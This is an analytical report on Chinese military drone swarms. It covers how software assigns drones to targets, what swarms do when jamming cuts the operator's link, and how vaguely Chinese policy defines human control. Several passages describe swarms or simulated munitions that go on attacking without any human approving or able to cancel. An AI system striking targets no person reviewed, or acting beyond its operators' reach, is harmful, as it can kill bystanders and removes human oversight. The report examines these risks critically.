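| 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 15 minutes | **6 minutes** |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 minutes | 7 minutes |

The lowest total flight time is 13 minutes, with drone A going to vehicle 2, drone B to vehicle 1 and drone C to vehicle 3. Drone A's flight is one minute longer than its shortest option, but sending drone B to vehicle 1 saves much more than that.

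The best assignment depends on what the software has to minimise. If the commander cares about finishing early, drone A should go to vehicle 3, drone B to vehicle 1 and drone C to vehicle 2. The drones fly for 15 minutes in total, two more than before, but they inspect the last vehicle after six minutes instead of seven. People choose what to minimise when they design the software or set up the mission, even if nobody looks at the individual assignments afterwards.

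Ten drones can be matched to ten vehicles in 3,628,800 ways. Long-established mathematical methods find the lowest total without trying every one, so the calculation is routine for a computer. Real missions are harder because the numbers in the table keep changing and flight time is only one consideration. According to Liang, the Hongshan management software, for example, takes into account the mission's aims, information about the surroundings and models of what each vehicle can do.

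The table also changes when drones are lost. In the text from 央视军事, Zhang describes Atlas drones in three groups, where one seals off an area, a second circles while searching it and tracking objects, and a third waits in reserve. If drones are destroyed or the tasks change, the reserve can fill the gaps immediately. In the example, a reserve drone D could take over vehicle 1 if drone B crashed, while A and C carried on. Software could also recalculate the whole table, and A might then change course halfway to its vehicle.

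Zhang does not say whether software or the operator sends the reserve forward. CCTV says the control algorithm lets drones share information and adjust their positions, which would keep them in formation but is not the same as choosing tasks. CETC later claimed to have mastered dynamic task allocation, so software can probably send the reserve forward, but nobody has published a record of it doing so in the Atlas test.

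### Approving the targets without choosing the drones

Suppose the three vehicles are military targets, and an officer has examined images of all three and approved an attack on each. One drone goes to each vehicle in all six arrangements, so the drones attack the same three vehicles whichever arrangement is used. The officer has decided what the swarm will hit without knowing which drone will hit each vehicle, and software can swap drones A and B on the way without changing that decision.

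This only works if the drones are interchangeable. CCTV describes drones of several sizes with various payloads, and a larger warhead may endanger a house that a smaller one would spare. If drone C carried the larger warhead and vehicle 3 stood beside a house, the officer could forbid that pairing and leave the rest to the software. The best remaining arrangement in the example takes only slightly longer, 15 minutes instead of 13.

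When there are too few drones, the software can determine which crew survives. If drone C is lost and there is no reserve, the most efficient plan sends A to vehicle 2 and B to vehicle 1, and vehicle 3 escapes because it is far away. The officer approved all three attacks, so the software stays within that approval. If it also weights vehicles by estimated threat, the choice of which vehicle to spare depends on an assessment that the officer may never have seen.

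Approvals can also go out of date. Depending on the arrangement, a drone reaches vehicle 2 after three, six or seven minutes. A road that was empty in the officer's image may have a school bus on it by the seventh minute. The officer could let the approval lapse after seven minutes, which would exclude the two arrangements with an eight-minute flight, or require a second look just before each strike. The second look is safer, but it brings back some of the work that a single operator of a large swarm was supposed to avoid.

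None of the accounts of Atlas mentions such restrictions. They would matter little on a range with one target of interest and no bystanders, but a great deal if the swarm had 30 targets in a town.

### The limits that CETC admits

CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute, where Zhang works, published its assessment of Chinese swarms on 6 September 2026. By Liang's account, the institute warned that the spectacle of hundreds of drones flying together does not make a swarm effective in combat, and it complained that parts of the industry put hype ahead of results. It named a weakness in each of the five areas of capability it reviewed.

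| Area | What the institute claims | What it says is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of one drone type recover on their own from losses, interference and broken communications | The same resilience in mixed swarms that operate across air, land and sea |
| Situational awareness | Several drones combine their data to screen targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Reliable awareness of small targets in cluttered surroundings |
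| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and reallocate tasks | New tactics and adaptation against an opponent who fights back |
| Mission execution | Swarms support every step from reconnaissance to damage assessment | Coordination with land and sea vehicles and with other armed services |
| Learning and evolution | Swarms improve through trial and error and simulated contests | Fully autonomous learning while the system is in use |

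The assessment is more useful than an ordinary promotional article because it admits gaps. The institute has some interest in reporting these gaps, since it does this kind of research and calls for more of it in several of the areas where it finds them. Liang's summary gives no error rates or test conditions for any of the five areas, so readers cannot check a word such as "mature" against measured results.

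The gap in situational awareness most directly affects target identification. A command vehicle in the open is large and has little around it. A small military target on a village street is harder to recognise because sensors also pick up clutter, such as parked cars and market stalls. The institute does not mention civilians, but they tend to be in such places. The weakness it admits is therefore likely to be worst where a wrong identification would do the most harm.

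Using more drones helps with this only up to a point. If each of three drones has a one-in-ten chance of misidentifying a vehicle, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same vehicle only once in a thousand cases. But drones of the same type probably run the same software, and if that software was not trained on a certain kind of farm machine, all three may make the same mistake, even from different angles. The chance of all three being wrong could then be close to one in ten, and an operator who sees them agree may be more confident than the evidence justifies.

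By the institute's account, the technology for dividing the work is more developed than that for identifying difficult targets. This favours having people approve the targets and software assign the drones, though the institute does not draw this conclusion.

The missing tactics in planning and decision-making are also a reason for caution about the March demonstration. The testers chose lookalikes and set them out in the strike zone, but CCTV reports no opponent trying to defeat the swarm. After the reconnaissance, an enemy could move the real vehicle, change its appearance or replace it with a decoy. Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military commentator quoted by Liang, credits Atlas with "precision engagement", and the hit on camera supports that for a cooperative target. The institute itself leaves partly open how the swarm would cope with deliberate deception.

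The broadcast and the assessment differ somewhat on mixed swarms. In March, CCTV presented drones of varying sizes as complementing one another within the swarm. In September, the institute described single-type swarms as the mature technology and expected mixed ones to become viable gradually, after further breakthroughs. The two accounts are consistent if "mixed" mainly means combinations of aircraft, land vehicles and boats. If it also covers different kinds of drone, the layered swarm on television was closer to a plan than a finished system.

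The institute reports that swarms have moved beyond fixed programming and now improve through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts according to how well they work. If this happens before deployment, testers can examine the finished version and operators can learn how it tends to behave. A swarm that kept learning during a mission might treat a vehicle differently on the third day than on the first, so an officer who approved a target type at the start could no longer rely on the earlier tests to know what the software would count as a match. The institute describes fully autonomous learning of this kind as a future development.

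## What a swarm does when contact with the operator is lost

An operator can approve or cancel an attack only while the link to the swarm works. Jamming, distance, hills or a broken transmitter can cut the link, and a crew may also stop transmitting on purpose. *Cooperative UAV search strategy based on DMPC-AACO algorithm in restricted communication scenarios*, a study by two Chinese universities and a PLA Air Force unit, lists interference and mission rules on radio use as reasons drones may have to search with little communication. Commanders can therefore expect to lose contact at times and can decide before launch what the drones should do when that happens.

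### Three connections that can fail

Suppose 40 drones are searching a valley for a radar truck. The operator sends them orders and receives their images over one link. The drones use links with each other to share what they have seen and divide the work, and they use satellite navigation signals to determine their positions.

Losing the operator's link is the only one of the three failures that directly removes human control. The drones may still be able to determine their positions, share what they detect and follow the truck, but nobody can approve an attack or call one off.

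If the links between the drones fail, two of them may follow the same truck and leave part of the area unsearched. But an operator who can still reach each drone can approve or cancel its attack. If a drone loses satellite navigation, it may drift off course, but the operator can still watch its video and order it not to strike.

Losing the links between drones or losing satellite navigation can still weaken human control indirectly. Drones can relay messages, so an operator in touch with one drone may be able to reach all 40. If the links between them break, an order to cancel might reach 30 drones while the other ten carry on. Losing satellite navigation undermines the limits that people set before launch. A drone that has drifted two kilometres may be searching a village while its software still places it over the valley, so the boundary on the operator's map doesn't protect the village.

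An enemy may also jam all three connections at once. A drone ordered to fly home when it loses its operator may then be unable to find the way. A report that a swarm "resists jamming" could refer to any of these connections, so readers can learn little about human control from it unless it also specifies which one the engineers protected.

### Possible responses to a lost link

The table sets out five things a drone can do when it loses its operator.

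| Response | Does an attack follow? | What remains of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | No | People get the drone back and can decide again |
| Land | No | The mission ends, but people must recover a drone that may be armed |
| Circle and wait | Not while the link is down | The decision stays with the operator until fuel runs low |
| Finish an approved attack | Yes, on the target a person approved | A person chose the target but can no longer cancel |
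| Go on seeking new targets | Yes, on targets that no person has reviewed | Only the limits that people set before launch |

Some civilian swarms already use automatic landing. An article carried by the China Aerospace Studies Institute describes a light show by the Chinese company Ehang with more than 1,000 drones, in which any drone that cannot reach its programmed position lands by itself. This suits small unarmed aircraft over a cleared area, but an armed drone that lands in a field leaves explosives where a farmer or an enemy soldier may find them.

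A swarm that finishes an approved attack after losing contact is acting like many existing missiles, which fly to a fixed target and cannot be called back, but whose target was still chosen by a person. If the swarm seeks new targets instead, the human is out of the loop, even if the same drones needed approval for every strike a minute earlier.

A swarm can also combine responses. Its drones might keep formation, continue searching and record what they find, but hold their fire until contact is restored. The phrase "continues its mission" can therefore mean anything from taking photographs to attacking trucks.

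An operator who supervises a swarm "on the loop" may send nothing when they agree with an attack. If the software does not check whether the link still works, it will treat silence caused by jamming as agreement. This check does not require artificial intelligence, but someone has to decide that the attack must stop if the check fails.

### When the link fails before or after approval

In the invented mission below, the operator has ordered a swarm to search a valley and to attack only with approval. The two versions differ only in whether jamming starts before or after the operator answers a request for approval.

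| Time | The link fails before approval | The link fails after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The swarm takes off | The swarm takes off |
| 14:12 | Software labels a vehicle as a radar truck and sends an image | Software labels a vehicle as a radar truck and sends an image |
| 14:13 | Jamming cuts the link before the operator answers | The operator studies the image and approves the attack |
| 14:14 | A drone follows the truck without approval | Jamming cuts the link while a drone is on its way |
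| 14:18 | A bus stops beside the truck | A bus stops beside the truck |
| 14:20 | The drone is close enough to strike, but nobody has approved it | The drone is close enough to strike, and nobody can cancel |
| 14:25 | Another drone finds a second truck | Another drone finds a second truck |

In the first version, the drone obeys the operator's order only if it holds its fire. It can circle until the link returns, or leave the jammed area to try to restore contact. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm* lists the newer Swarm II system's top speed as 100 kilometres per hour and its endurance as more than an hour. At that speed, flying ten kilometres out of the jamming and back would take 12 minutes. The truck may be gone by then, but a person would have made the decision. If the drone strikes at 14:20 instead, it acts on a software label that nobody checked, and the vehicle may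 be a timber lorry.

The second version is harder. The operator looked at the truck and approved the attack, so a strike at 14:20 carries out a human decision, but one made seven minutes earlier, before the bus arrived. If the drone breaks off, it spares the passengers but lets the truck escape. Software could watch for new vehicles near the target and cancel the strike by itself, but the passengers' safety would then depend on whether it recognises a bus.

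Suppose the truck also drives under some trees at 14:16 and a similar vehicle comes out on the other side. The approval covers the first vehicle, and no person is available to judge whether the drone is still following it. The case of the second truck, at 14:25, is simpler because nobody has approved an attack on it in either version. A drone that strikes it has gone from finishing an attack to seeking new targets.

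The two versions no longer differ if the commander gave a broader order at 14:00, such as "attack any radar truck in the valley". The approval then came before the jamming in both versions, and the swarm may attack both trucks. An army could truthfully report that its drones attack only approved targets after losing contact, even though nobody had seen either truck when the commander approved the attack. How much control humans keep after contact is lost depends heavily on how specific the last order was.

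### What researchers regard as a normal response

Much work on jamming aims to stop the link from failing. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field in a leading Chinese aeronautics journal. It covers electromagnetic interference, sensing errors and changes in the surroundings, such as bad weather, and groups the countermeasures by whether they help a swarm communicate, sense or control its flight. The table gives four of the paper's examples and adds the consequence of each for an operator.

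| Function | Problem | Measure in the review | Consequence for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Jamming drowns out the signal | Switch frequencies or spread the signal across them | The link is more likely to survive |
| Communication | An enemy sends deceptive signals | Encrypt messages and verify commands | Others cannot easily give orders in the operator's name |
| Sensing | An enemy plants false targets | Mark or remove abnormal data | The operator sees fewer false reports |
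| Control | Terrain hides the target | Plan a new route or change the viewing angle | The mission can go on, with or without the operator |

Zhao and colleagues recommend different measures for different aircraft. Very small drones can change frequencies and switch to another link. Multirotor drones can also relay messages. Fixed-wing drones, the type used in the Chinese swarm tests, can direct their radio beams, adapt their signals or manoeuvre away from the interference. Large, long-endurance aircraft have backup links, including satellite links. For some aircraft, they also list navigation that combines several sources, which helps when satellite signals are unreliable.

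Most of these measures help preserve human control while they work. An operator whose signal gets through on another frequency can still cancel an attack. Verifying commands also helps, because without it an enemy could send a false signal to abort an attack or, far worse, to start one.

These lists do not include attacking without contact with the operator. This is weak evidence about weapons, because the review covers civilian uses such as mapping disaster areas and delivering goods in cities. Zhao and colleagues describe swarms as working in "autonomous or semi-autonomous modes" and treat continued operation under interference as a matter of reliability. In an armed swarm, the same reliability could keep an attack going after the person responsible can no longer stop it.

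### The claim about NUDT's swarm

In English, the claim that NUDT's swarm can work without its operator comes from a Tom's Hardware report on the January 2026 test, also carried by 3DTested. According to the report, an anti-jamming algorithm lets the drones "continue operating even without contact from an operator". The headline refers only to the drones cooperating after they lose communication. The quoted sentence paraphrases Chinese coverage, and neither Xiang Xiaojia's quoted remarks nor CCTV's mention losing contact with the operator.

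The sentence conflates two abilities. An anti-jamming algorithm might preserve human control by keeping the operator's link working, for instance by changing frequency. It might also preserve the mission by letting the drones manage after the link has failed. The term "anti-jamming" could refer to either ability, but 3DTested describes only the second result.

"Operating" is also vague. The report lists reconnaissance and strikes among the tasks the drones divide, but it doesn't say that either continues under jamming. A swarm that only flew in formation and shared data would still be "operating". The coverage also doesn't mention anyone jamming it during the test, so the claim may describe what the engineers designed the swarm to do rather than what they demonstrated.

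CETC's claim that swarms of one drone type recover from broken communications is similarly broad. According to Liang, CETC named resistance to jamming in the same assessment as one of the areas where China should prioritize research breakthroughs, so it evidently does not consider the problem solved.

### "Coordination without communication"

The English phrase "coordination without communication" comes from a South China Morning Post report on Zhang Wei, the CETC engineer who commented on the Atlas demonstration, according to eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare*. Zhang's original expression, in the CCTV programme 无人之竞, is 无通信可交互, literally "able to interact without communication". 央视军事 published the programme's text on 26 March 2026. In it, Zhang says the goal is for drones to "understand" their companions' intentions, so that they know how to complete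 a task together even with no signal.

For Zhang, enabling drones to understand their teammates' intentions was still a goal, the first of three directions for future work. The second was navigation without satellites, and the third was the large-scale autonomy without human operation described in the previous section. FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, an English transcript of the programme, keeps the word "goal": "The goal is to enable drones to understand the intentions of their teammates". The Foreign Policy Research Institute again omits the word, quoting the engineers as claiming that "even with zero signal" the drones "still know how to complete the mission together".

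Zhang's list matches the three connections quite closely. Interaction without communication concerns the links between drones, since the drones are meant to understand their companions' intentions. Navigation without satellites concerns position. Only the third aim, a swarm that does not need an operator, concerns the operator directly. Zhang does not describe a swarm that waits to regain contact with its operator, though he was summarising technical ambitions for a television audience and had little reason to discuss safeguards.

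Drones with the same software and orders could coordinate without communicating if each observes what the others are doing and works out which task remains. This method is less reliable when the drones see different things. Suppose one drone sees the bus arrive and breaks off its attack. A second drone, on the other side of the truck, cannot see the bus. It may infer from the first drone's departure that the attack failed and that it should now attack instead.

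The programme's text does not specify whether the "task" that drones complete without a signal includes an attack. Reading it to include one is natural, because the word appears after a demonstration in which the swarm's main task was to strike a command vehicle. But this is an inference about a system that Zhang was still hoping to build.

### Research in which the attack goes on

One Chinese study, *Autonomous Attack Decision-making of Missile Swarm on Ground Targets* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), states explicitly that attacks continue when contact with the operator is lost. It simulates a group of loitering munitions that hunt well-defended moving ground targets and cannot communicate. Each munition relies on its own camera to recognise a target and judge how badly earlier strikes have damaged it. The study comes from NUDT's College of Intelligence Science, where Xiang also works.

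On its final approach, each munition reassesses the target and decides for itself whether to continue the attack. In the simulations, the group completely destroyed the moving targets in the area and wasted less ammunition. The study's summary presents the reassessment as a way to avoid hitting a target that is already destroyed. It does not mention an operator or any check for bystanders or a surrender.

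Xu and colleagues' study shows that researchers at the university behind the January test have worked on attacks without any communication, as well as on flight. *Multi-target Assignment Method for Missile Swarms in Communication Denied Environments* (2022), an earlier paper by Qiu, Hu and colleagues, addressed how missiles can divide several targets among themselves under similar conditions. Xu and colleagues report only simulations, and the shared college does not show that the swarm on television uses their method.

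Tu, Song and Yang (2026) describe the same possibility in general terms in *当无人机拥有“智慧大脑”后*, an article in the PLA's newspaper. They write that in advanced uses of autonomy, a drone could lie in wait, detect a valuable target, and attack it without waiting for instructions from the rear. Their examples are mostly foreign, including a Turkish live-fire swarm test and an American system whose drones can carry on if the command platform is destroyed. The article is evidence of how PLA writers understand the technology, but it does not describe the settings of any Chinese weapon.

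NUDT's swarm can reportedly keep "operating" without its operator. CETC wants its drones to complete tasks together without any signal, and researchers at NUDT have simulated munitions that go on attacking. No public source shows a Chinese swarm in service that is set either to seek new targets or to hold its fire after it loses contact.

### A simulated swarm that hunts through jamming

In June 2026 an algorithm from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an drew wide coverage for a supposed "100 percent kill rate". *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations* (Zhang Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm, called HG-STR (Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning). The algorithm is designed for a swarm whose communication network keeps breaking into pieces while the targets move and each drone sees only part of the area.

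Each drone builds its own graph, in which the points are other drones, moving targets and areas to search, and the lines show how they are related. The graph is "heterogeneous", meaning that the software handles each of these kinds of object differently. The software stores earlier observations, so a drone that loses sight of a truck does not have to start again. It also selects the most useful information from any messages that still arrive. It then chooses which object each drone should deal with and how much of the drone's resources to commit.

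IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reports that ten drones in the simulation operated in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres, found and destroyed all their assigned targets, and flew a shorter total distance. Each drone's point on the graph holds its position, speed, remaining ammunition and earlier assignments. Each target's point holds its location and how much more damage is needed to destroy it. The software took 6.6 milliseconds to make a decision.

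Zhang Dong and colleagues found that HG-STR raised the task completion rate by 37.14 per cent over traditional methods that follow fixed rules. The older methods therefore completed at most about 73 per cent of tasks if the increase is relative, or at most about 63 per cent if it is in percentage points. HG-STR's advantage over methods that search for the best plan for the whole swarm was speed, as it made each decision in milliseconds instead of seconds. The swarm still succeeded in 94 per cent of missions when the drones could communicate only over very short distances.

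The 94 per cent figure applies to jamming and is lower than the perfect score in the headlines. Both can be correct if they come from different conditions. Even in the harder condition, nearby drones could still exchange messages. In this respect, the test was easier than operating in the silence that Xu and colleagues simulated at NUDT or that Zhang Wei described as a goal.

The model, as the paper's summary and the press describe it, contains drones, targets and search areas but no operator. One layer of the software makes tactical choices and another carries them out, and neither waits for a person's approval. People make their decisions before the simulation starts, when they choose the targets' properties and set the goal. The communication that fails is between drones, so the study does not test what happens when a swarm loses contact with its operator.

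Press accounts differ on who argued that such swarms could enter areas cut off from human command. IBTimes UK attributes the argument to the researchers, while SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) attributes very similar words to a Beijing-based defence expert who spoke to the South China Morning Post. The expert imagined a swarm sent into a jammed area with one final order to "find and kill them all". This was an outsider's idea of how an army might use the method, and the paper's summary contains nothing like it.

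The simulation also assumes that much of the identification problem is already solved. In IBTimes UK's description, each target enters the graph already identified, with a location and an amount of damage still to inflict. The description doesn't mention vehicles that might turn out to be civilian. A "100 percent kill rate" under these conditions measures how well the drones find and share out known enemies, not how often they would attack somebody else. DroneXL was sceptical for related reasons, saying that weather, deception, damaged sensors and civilians, among other things, could spoil the result in combat.

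DroneXL also describes terrain, airspace and sources of jamming as parts of the graph, with forests as concealment. The paper's summary lists only drones, targets and search areas, so the other elements may be illustrations of the idea rather than parts of the simulation.

According to SOFX, the researchers plan to test the method in real flight, on small onboard computers. They also want it to cope with delayed signals and corrupted data. These are harder to handle than missing messages in one respect, because a drone can detect that it has received no update and that its information is old, but it may treat a late or false position for a truck as current and correct.

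In many missions, a person would have time to look at a target while the drone was flying towards it, even though the decision time is only 6.6 milliseconds. A ten-second review would take about 1,500 times as long, but a drone at 100 kilometres per hour needs an hour to cross the simulated area. The obstacle to human approval would be getting the image to that person through the jamming.

### Why armed forces want a swarm that outlasts jamming

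Jamming is a cheap and common defence against drones. DroneXL calls electronic warfare the main reason that drone offensives stall, and points to Ukraine, where drones often lose their control links or track of their position when they enter contested airspace. If one transmitter can cut 200 aircraft off from their operator, the defender does not need to shoot them down. Tu, Song and Yang justify autonomy on the grounds that drones relying on remote control and satellite navigation lose much of their fighting power once they are cut off.

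If every drone in a swarm turns back when it loses contact, an enemy who knows this can protect a radar site from an expensive weapon by jamming the approaches. Any army therefore has a strong incentive to let the drones continue, and that incentive grows as jamming becomes more effective. DroneXL notes that the United States, Russia and NATO countries are also pursuing autonomous swarms.

A defender's jamming may cut off the operator without stopping the attack. Suppose a town jams a swarm's communications to protect its power station. If the swarm holds its fire when it loses contact, the jamming protects the town. If the swarm keeps seeking new targets, the power station is still in danger, and so is a bus that the operator would have spotted. In that case, jamming has made the attack less discriminating. It could also keep an order to stop from reaching the drones after a ceasefire.

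A swarm can resist jamming without that outcome. Better links keep the operator involved. Drones that lose contact can keep scouting and navigating while holding their fire, or attack a target, such as a bridge, that a person approved before launch. Either restriction means giving up some mobile targets, which are often the ones a commander most wants to hit. Making the drones stop after, say, 20 minutes can also limit the danger, though nobody could intervene before then.

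Tu, Song and Yang ask whether clear and reliable rules exist as armies hand more of the kill chain to algorithms. A rule for a lost link could be short, but it would have to state whether a drone may attack without contact, which earlier approvals remain valid, and for how long. Neither CETC nor NUDT has published such a rule. The answer for Atlas or NUDT's swarm would matter in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons as well as on the battlefield, because China's definition of a prohibited weapon depends partly on whether anyone can stop it.

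## What Chinese policy and military writing say about human control

Since 2021, China has told other governments that weapons using artificial intelligence must be under human control. The official wording does not require a person to approve every attack. The closest it comes is a call for people to be able to suspend a weapon, and it leaves open who approves a target and how specific the approval must be. If a person did have to approve every attack, a swarm that lost contact with its operator would have to hold its fire until contact returned.

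### What the official statements ask for

Seven months before China (2022) defined the weapons it would prohibit, its diplomats submitted a broader paper on military AI to a CCW review conference. Disarmament ambassador Li Song called it China's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) centers on the demand that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". It also says countries must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time".

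Someone who can suspend a weapon at any time is at least on the loop. An operator who watches a swarm and can call off its attacks would meet this demand without approving any of them. Jamming makes this harder, but the paper asks only for "efforts", so a government could argue that fitting a jam-resistant radio was enough. The paper also doesn't define which weapons are "relevant".

China also asks for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle, taking into account the combat environment and the type of weapon. That could mean an operator studying each target, but also an engineer testing the recognition software or an officer entering a search area before launch. China says countries should train operators and treat humans as the "final subject of responsibility". This assigns responsibility for an attack without specifying who decides on it. A commander who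 orders a swarm to attack any radar truck in a valley can be fully responsible for a timber lorry it hits by mistake, without having seen the lorry.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is less specific about weapons because it covers AI in general. Its sentence on human control concerns "R&D entities", which should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. A company could follow this advice by adding a stop command and a log. On military AI, the initiative calls only for countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude". It does not mention targets or the approval or supervision of an attack.

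The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), a speech to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, says that weapons "should remain under human control" but does not explain what control involves. The ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025) goes back to "must" instead of "should", again without an explanation.

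China's Defence Ministry is closer to the PLA than the diplomats are. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, answering a question about reports that the United States wanted unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). No other official statement comes as close to demanding a human decision before each killing. But Jiang was criticising another country's forces, and he did not describe how the PLA approves its own attacks.

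His answer is also firmer in English than in Chinese. The ministry published both versions in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026). In the English text, all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". The Chinese text has no such clause, only the more general statement that military uses of AI should be 由人主导, roughly "led by people".

| Statement | Does a person approve each attack? | Does a person supervise the attack? | Can a person stop it? |
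|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, December 2021 | Left open | Implied by the ability to suspend | Countries must make efforts to ensure this |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Left open | Left open; developers should make AI that people can monitor | Left open |
| UN speech, October 2024 | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| UN submission, April 2025 | Left open | Left open | Left open |
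| Defence Ministry, March 2026 | Left open, but algorithms should not decide life and death | Left open | Left open |

This looseness is consistent with Qiao-Franco and Bode's *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), which found "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the subject, despite the country's repeated support for a legal ban on LAWS. For example, "under human control" could describe both a swarm whose operator approves every target and a swarm whose operator can only cancel an attack.

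Other governments are also vague about human control. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a report published by Tsinghua University, note that states in the UN talks disagree about its technical, operational and decision-making sides. A swarm might be strong on one side and weak on another, for example if it has a dependable stop signal but nobody judges the targets before it attacks them. The GGE's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" also does not require approval of each attack.

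### Rules for China's own forces

All these statements are recommendations for countries in general, and none mentions a binding Chinese rule on autonomy in the PLA's weapons. In its 2025 submission, China urges every country to "establish and improve domestic legal and regulatory systems" suited to its national conditions, but does not list any laws or regulations of its own.

The statements also do not describe how China checks whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, requires states to make this check when they develop or acquire a weapon, but does not require them to publish the result. A useful review of a swarm would cover how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones and what the drones do after losing contact. The 2021 paper says countries should ensure that new weapons comply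 with international humanitarian law, but it names no reviewing body, procedure or completed review.

China can be much more specific about compliance in other fields. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that inspectors had made 701 visits to Chinese sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024. On conventional weapons, the ministry says that China fulfils its CCW obligations but does not mention weapons reviews. Much of the difference comes from the treaties, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspection system and the CCW does not.

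The PLA may well have secret rules on autonomy. Armed forces often don't disclose when their troops may open fire, because an enemy could exploit that knowledge. Even if a secret rule were strict and bound every swarm operator, other states could not tell whether a particular swarm complied with it.

### Delegating decisions to officers

Chinese military authors discuss delegation more concretely than the diplomats do, although their recent articles concern delegation to officers rather than machines. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, had run at least four articles since 30 July on giving frontline commanders more freedom. The first called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". Under mission command, a superior sets the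 objective and the subordinate chooses the method, so a unit that receives no new orders can keep acting on its superior's intent.

In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that rigid command had made forces in recent conflicts "miss opportunities" because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They proposed that a frontline unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow once conditions settle. They also pointed out that long-range weapons can easily hit large, fixed command posts, and that a unit that already has authority can keep fighting after losing its headquarters. But they wanted strategic and campaign-level operations to stay under central command.

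Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute followed in November with an article on Delta, the Ukrainian system that shares targeting data with frontline units. They write that troops can strike without further approval if the target is inside their assigned area and they received the authority beforehand. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote. The article ran on the newspaper's foreign-military page, so it is weaker evidence of the PLA's plans than a proposal for PLA units would be.

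The delay these writers criticize comes mostly from asking superiors for approval. Suppose a strike request has to pass through three headquarters and each takes five minutes. In those 15 minutes, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers ten kilometres. If the operator may decide alone and studies the image for ten seconds, the truck covers about 110 metres. Letting the operator decide therefore saves nearly all the time, and a person still looks at the target. Speed is a reason to remove that person only when there are too many targets to review or the operator has lost contact.

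The Ukrainian arrangement would also work differently with a swarm. A soldier with authority over an area still has to judge whether each vehicle is military. If a commander gave a swarm the same authority, software would make that judgement, and the commander would be approving a class of targets instead of particular vehicles. DroneXL does not report that any of the PLA Daily writers proposed this. In another article in the newspaper, Tu, Song and Yang came closer, describing drones that could lie in wait and attack without instructions from the rear.

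### The commander's final authority over AI

When PLA Daily discusses AI in command, it regularly says that a human commander makes the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly gave the commander final authority over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for them, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number of articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513. Such statements therefore became more common relative to coverage of AI, from about one for every 21 articles on AI in 2018 to one for every 16 in 2025.

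Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases and did not classify each article by hand. The counts measure how often PLA Daily uses this language, but an article can use it without setting out a rule for a weapon. Because the newspaper is the organ of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, Lim treats the assurances as evidence of what the institution is committed to saying, not of what officers privately believe.

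The main reason Chinese writers give for keeping a human in charge is responsibility. A 2025 article argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Another reason is ability. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), PLA Daily said that AI works within predefined limits and often lacks originality, whereas a human commander can respond to a changing situation and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. The newspaper preferred a model in which humans plan and AI executes, with some human oversight.

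"Humans plan and AI executes" could still cover a swarm that attacks without a human approving each target. The commander would plan the attack by choosing the valley, the type of vehicle and the time limit, and the software would execute it by finding and hitting the vehicles. Lim reports that PLA Daily also discusses the three degrees of human control, with commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the power to intervene, which resembles a human on the loop. In this sense, a commander can have final authority even if nobody looks at the individual targets.

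Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) describe PLA thinking similarly in *China's War Wolves*, a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They summarise it as "human-set intent, machine-executed operations", in which machines carry out tasks and reassign units within limits that commanders set. However, they take the phrase from a Chinese article whose title refers to foreign militaries. The phrase may therefore reflect how PLA authors see other armies, and it is weak evidence that the PLA has adopted the model.

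Other articles in the newspaper call for faster adoption. Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports on a commentary that urged the PLA to integrate AI faster and called adopting it "inevitable". The two messages are compatible as long as AI only advises, but they conflict when the software is useful because it acts before a commander can.

### The Party's interest in central control

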